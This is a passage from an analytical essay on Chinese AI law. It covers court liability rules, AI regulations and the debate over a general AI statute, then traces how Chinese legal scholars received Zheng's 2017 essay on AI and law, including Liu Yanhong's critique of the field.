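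The court chose fault liability partly to protect the industry. Shen Weixing says the main worry during drafting was that the rules would hold back technology, and that under fault liability a careful company need not fear paying for every accident. For a similar reason, developers who release code for free and disclose its functions and risks may escape liability. But the court's adjudication committee also wanted to restrain developers' and providers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. Fault liability can serve both aims only if judges require a high level of care, and the opinion leaves much of that decision to them.

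### Regulation before the harm

Companies face liability after someone is hurt, but China also regulates AI in advance, mostly through separate rules for particular services. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A panorama of China's AI regulations"), a guide from the law firm Han Kun by Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (解石坡, 任正奇, 周浪西, 2026), starts with the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which cover uses such as feeds, search rankings and the dispatch of work. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations and may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning generated text, voices and images, followed in January 2023, and the interim measures on generative AI took effect that August.

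Under both the 2022 and the 2023 rules, providers must register their algorithms with the authorities if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which were early concerns of regulators. This requirement covers a popular video app, but it would not help Li, whose case concerns a car that fails to detect umbrellas. For cars, protection comes from technical standards. A compulsory national standard for driver-assistance systems takes effect on 1 January 2027. It may also help claimants, because under Chinese product law a car that fails a compulsory safety standard is defective.

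The number of separate rules has kept growing. The May 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, listed new measures on ethics review, AI services that imitate human company, and AI agents. By the July issue, the measures on human-like services were in force, and the internet regulator had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign. Sometimes a regulation and the court's opinion cover the same conduct. The 2022 rules banned unreasonable price differences, for example, and the opinion confirms that customers harmed by such differences can claim damages.

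A general AI law would bring at least some of this together. Zhang (2026) reports in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify* that the State Council said in May 2026 it was working on "comprehensive legislation". In July the national planning agency called for faster work on an AI law. Experts told Zhang that the lack of a unified framework was hampering the courts, but the court in Zhang's main example needed no AI statute to reach its decision. A Hangzhou technology company told a worker that AI could replace him, and dismissed him after he refused a demotion and a pay cut. The court ruled for the worker because saving money with AI was not a "material change in objective circumstances", the test in existing labour law.

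By 2024 most Chinese scholars in the field favoured a statute, and groups of them had drafted two. They still disagreed about its aims, structure and particular rules, as the editors noted in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a forum with Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and others. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* ("China's AI legislation: from preventing risk to seeking fit"), published in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* in June 2026, raises a more basic objection. It opposes early, strict and comprehensive regulation built around a list of dangers, arguing that such a list treats AI as one thing and ignores differences in ability, setting and stage of development. The essay traces many of the risks to a mismatch between 能 and 智, roughly what a system can do and how intelligently it does it, and argues that the law should fit both to the task.

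This describes Zhao's car well. It can steer and brake perfectly, but it doesn't recognise a person behind an umbrella, so a sensible rule might keep it off crowded streets in the rain until it does. The approach gives less guidance on a general chatbot, which has no single task to fit. A list of dangers is cruder, but a company can at least check its product against it. Neither approach by itself determines who pays the last 100,000 yuan when an accident involves no fault and no defect. A statute could settle that by raising compulsory insurance or creating a compensation fund, which seems a better use of a new law than repeating duties courts can already find in the Civil Code.

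## How Chinese legal scholars received the essay

There is no reliable count of citations to Zheng's essay, so we can't rank it against other Chinese papers on AI and law from 2017 and 2018. Footnotes give a rougher picture. Although the essay has a reputation for being widely cited, none of the 169 numbered notes and references in three long articles from 2018 and Liu Yanhong's 2019 attack on the field cites it. The 2018 articles are Yu Chengfeng's "The 'death' of law", Ma Changshan's *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal change in the age of the intelligent internet") and Mao Gaojie's (毛高杰) *人工智能法律问题探析* ("An analysis of the legal problems of AI").

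### Zheng the translator

Two of the four articles cite Zheng, but only as the translator of Fuller's *The Morality of Law*, not as a source on AI. Yu cites the translation for Fuller's eight requirements of good law, which Yu expects cheap computing power to undermine. Mao uses it for Fuller's distinction between the morality of duty and the morality of aspiration. Ji Weidong relied on the same translation in 2019, also without using Zheng as a source on AI.

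Ma's omission of Zheng's essay is the most telling, because Ma cites another article from the same issue of *Exploration and Free Views*, by Chen Zhong (陈钟). Ma takes from it the idea that people and machines are merging into a mixed system that needs its own norms. For law, Ma draws instead on Wu Handong (吴汉东), who published a law journal article on regulating AI in 2017. Ma adopts Wu's call for a new system of norms, but argues that robots are now weakening the old division between persons and things that Wu describes. An article by Li Sheng (李晟) on how AI transforms law was also cited more than Zheng's essay in this small sample, by both Yu and Mao.

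At least one early article, on how AI would affect lawyers' jobs, lists Zheng's essay among its references. The article's author expected AI to reshape the profession but thought it unlikely to replace lawyers as a whole. The reference list doesn't link the essay to any particular claim, so it is unclear whether the author agreed with Zheng.

Four articles are far too few to show that the field ignored Zheng. Yu's article appeared in its journal's second issue of 2018, perhaps too soon to take account of an essay published the previous October. Legal scholars may also prefer to cite law reviews, and people often read a general essay without citing it. Still, if the essay had started the Chinese debate, at least one of these authors would probably have mentioned it.

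### What the early papers argued

Yu uses the term "small laws" for rules drawn from large amounts of data to fit a particular situation. An example would be a city speed limit that a program recalculates every minute for each driver, using the weather, the traffic and the driver's record. Such a limit may prevent more accidents than a single limit for everyone, but it would fail several of Fuller's tests, since it would not be general or constant, and nobody could publish it in advance.

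Yu distinguishes technologies by how much they change law. Software that searches cases or drafts documents changes it little. A car that cannot exceed the speed limit changes it more, because it replaces the threat of a fine with a limit the driver cannot break. Yu thinks smart contracts, programs that carry out a deal automatically once its conditions are met, go further still because no court is needed to enforce the deal. In Yu's account, law "dies" when the delay between a new problem and a new rule shrinks towards zero.

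Yu's best argument, which draws on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, is that part of what we call liberty exists because governments could never afford to regulate everything. If checking every driver every minute costs almost nothing, a city needs some other reason to leave drivers alone. The prediction that law will die is weaker, because someone still has to decide how much delay the speed program should accept to prevent an injury, and that looks like a job for a legislature. Yu himself asked whether programmers could turn values such as fairness into code. By 2024, in "A new paradigm for legal AI", he was looking for ways to combine stable norms with learning from data, a much less drastic position than predicting the death of law.

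Ma expected law to change and survive. He thought existing law, built for industry and physical space, could not simply be extended to online platforms, data and algorithms. Companies such as Taobao already made rules for their users, punished violations and settled hundreds of thousands of disputes a year. Ma therefore described a three-way contest between the state, private companies with something like public power, and individuals. He wanted new ideas of justice for data, code and algorithms, and he favoured writing some legal rules into software.

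Ma also gives a good reason to be cautious about that last proposal. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers from private companies put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system, and thousands of people were treated wrongly as a result. A programmer who misreads a rule can harm everyone in the state, rather than only the people one official serves, and the applicants may assume that the computer is right.

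Mao doubted that "AI" named a single legal problem. Mao argued that law regulates conduct, while intelligence is a form of cognition, so legislators can't regulate it directly. They can address its effects, above all the power it gives to those who control it. Mao therefore proposed something like a tax on AI that would redistribute data and opportunities as well as money. This is hard to picture in practice, since a government can redistribute money far more easily than opportunities.

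Mao also grouped the opinions of the time by who held them. New legal service companies mostly expected AI to take over much of lawyers' work, while state bodies and judicial staff expected it to relieve overloaded courts and make judgments more consistent. Other writers examined several possible effects without reaching a single conclusion. Zheng's essay probably belongs with the last group because it covers four subjects, but this is a guess.

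### Liu Yanhong's attack

Liu thought much of this literature offended common sense, and accused legal scholars of attaching "AI" to unrelated topics, inventing problems, and presenting policy or technology questions as legal theory. Liu's article doesn't name Zheng in its text or its 23 notes, although Liu taught at Southeast University's law school, which hosted Zheng's lecture on AI.

The best examples support the complaint that scholars labelled ordinary technology as AI. One article in a leading law journal had treated cash machines, mobile banking and Alipay as AI, and discussed withdrawing money with a found or stolen bank card as a property crime of the AI age. China's first cash machine went into service in 1987, and lawyers had long ago debated whether a machine can be deceived. Scholars had also given much attention to a robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany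 in 2015. Liu replies that the robot was ordinary automated equipment, and that by the same reasoning a tractor accident would also raise a question of AI law.

Liu's own definition of AI, however, is too narrow. It requires a machine to choose for itself, and Liu endorses a list of five attributes that includes self-awareness and creativity. A self-driving car has no self-awareness, yet it raises harder questions about defects than a tractor does. Zheng's four subjects don't look like arbitrary labels under any sensible definition. Since Cui's court was already using AI, Zheng, a legal theorist in Shanghai, had good reason to ask how it would affect legal reasoning.

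Liu's main example of a false problem is Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in October 2017. Some legal scholars treated this as a test for theories of legal personhood and wondered whether dismantling Sophia might be murder. Liu, like many AI researchers, considered it a publicity stunt. Zheng is very unlikely to have based his essay on Sophia, because it was published the same month she became a citizen. He may have discussed robots with minds of their own without referring to her, but his subjects didn't require it, because lawyers' jobs and car accidents were real problems even without such robots.

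Liu then presents the field with a dilemma. Weak AI hardly challenges the law, while strong AI may never arrive and, if it did, would be too clever to obey the rules scholars are writing for it. This assumes that only a human-like machine can cause serious legal trouble. Colorado's benefits system was much simpler than weak AI, and it still wronged thousands of people. Liu concedes a similar point when warning that algorithms in courts can hide the prejudices of lawyers, programmers and companies, and complains that scholars had not properly asked why courts should use them.

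Liu's charge about policy rests on a defense of doctrinal legal scholarship, the systematic interpretation of existing rules, which keeps the parts of the law consistent and saves judges from working everything out again. Liu argues that scholars who solve one problem at a time can damage the rest of the system. For instance, some propose punishing robots by deleting their data or destroying them. Liu objects that repair shops do this to electronic devices every day, and that it isn't punishment because it causes the machine no suffering and expresses no blame. Liu concludes that AI has left the basic theory of law untouched, and that the only challenge is to apply old knowledge to new situations.

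This is probably the criticism Zheng's essay is most open to, since such a short, broad piece has little room for careful doctrinal analysis. But readers of a general journal may reasonably want to know what is at stake before learning which statutory provisions apply. Legal reasoning is also a theoretical subject.

The Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion on AI disputes is the best reply to Liu. It supports Liu in one respect, because it relies on existing laws. But those laws didn't settle whether a chatbot's provider is more like a producer or a host, so the court had to make a policy decision. Judges will make such decisions better if scholars have argued about them beforehand.

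Liu was right that discussion of AI in law was ahead of its actual use in 2019, and Zuo Weimin reached a similar conclusion about the courts that year. Despite attacking the field, Liu published an article in 2022 on the use and prospects of AI in smart courts.

### What made the field grow

The field kept growing after Liu's attack. Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang (宋保振, 赵强, 2024) review research from 2018 to 2023 in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）* ("Chinese digital law research: laying foundations and digging deeper") and describe an explosion of publications since 2017. They give no yearly figures, and "digital law" (数字法学) covers much more than AI, so their review doesn't show how much of the growth concerned Zheng's topics.

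Song and Zhao divide the research into stages, each of which follows something the state did:

- Work on smart courts accompanied a round of judicial reform.
- Privacy, platforms and algorithms became central as China drafted its Civil Code and its Personal Information Protection Law.
- A Party plenum in 2019 recognised data as a factor of production, like land or labour, and scholars turned to who owns data and how to trade it. Generative AI joined this work after ChatGPT appeared.

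These are better understood as overlapping strands, because the plenum came before China adopted either law. But each is clearly linked to state policy. Criminal lawyers, for example, studied online fraud and the misuse of personal data, and competition lawyers studied the power of platforms. Legal theorists argued over "digital human rights". Ma considered them part of a fourth generation of human rights, others thought they merely added digital content to older rights, and a third group took a middle position.

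Research funding also suggests that policy affected which subjects scholars had the time and staff to study. Liu and Ji both acknowledge major grants from the national social science fund for projects with the same title, on big data and the modernisation of China's trial system. The grants have consecutive numbers from 2017. Ma's article received money from a national programme for research interpreting the Party's Nineteenth Congress. The funding didn't necessarily determine their conclusions, since Ji wanted to limit what AI did in court and Liu ridiculed much of the field.

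The essay can have been at most a small cause of the field's growth, which would almost certainly have been much the same without it. Scholars were already publishing on both halves of its subject earlier in 2017. Wu Xiyu (吴习彧) wrote on whether AI could judge cases, and Si Xiao (司晓) and Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰) wrote on civil liability for self-driving cars and robots. Song and Zhao cite both works in their review, as well as Wu Handong's and other papers from 2017, but not Zheng's essay. The essay may have drawn in readers from outside law, who wouldn't appear in law journal footnotes, but there is no direct evidence of this.

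Song and Zhao accept part of Liu's criticism, agreeing that some authors still relabel technical problems as legal ones or force computer science terms onto law, and that much of the work follows fashionable topics. They also distinguish three kinds of research. The first treats technology as a tool for law, the second treats it as something for law to govern, and the third, more ambitious kind would rebuild legal theory on digital foundations. The first two correspond roughly to the two halves of Zheng's essay, legal AI and the law of AI. Song and Zhao judged that most Chinese work in 2024 still belonged to these two kinds and might for a long time.

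### Zheng after 2017

Song and Zhao cite only one of Zheng's later works, "Blockchain and the future rule of law" (区块链与未来法治), which appeared in 2018 in 东方法学. The same law journal published Liu's attack a year later. Song and Zhao cite the work, together with an article by Lei Lei (雷磊), for the view that digital rule of law should be understood as part of a new form that the rule of law will take, and that China should make its own version distinctive and influential abroad.

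Moving from AI to blockchain makes sense for someone interested in the future of courts. AI that helps decide cases is still used in a court to resolve a dispute. But a blockchain can record who owns a digital asset, and a smart contract can transfer it when the buyer pays, so the parties may never need a judge unless something goes wrong. Zheng's undated lecture in Nanjing also discussed the two technologies together.

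No later work by Zheng on algorithms is available for comparison, and the title of his blockchain article doesn't indicate whether he had changed his mind about AI. The article shows that he was still writing about technology and the future of law the year after the essay, now for lawyers.
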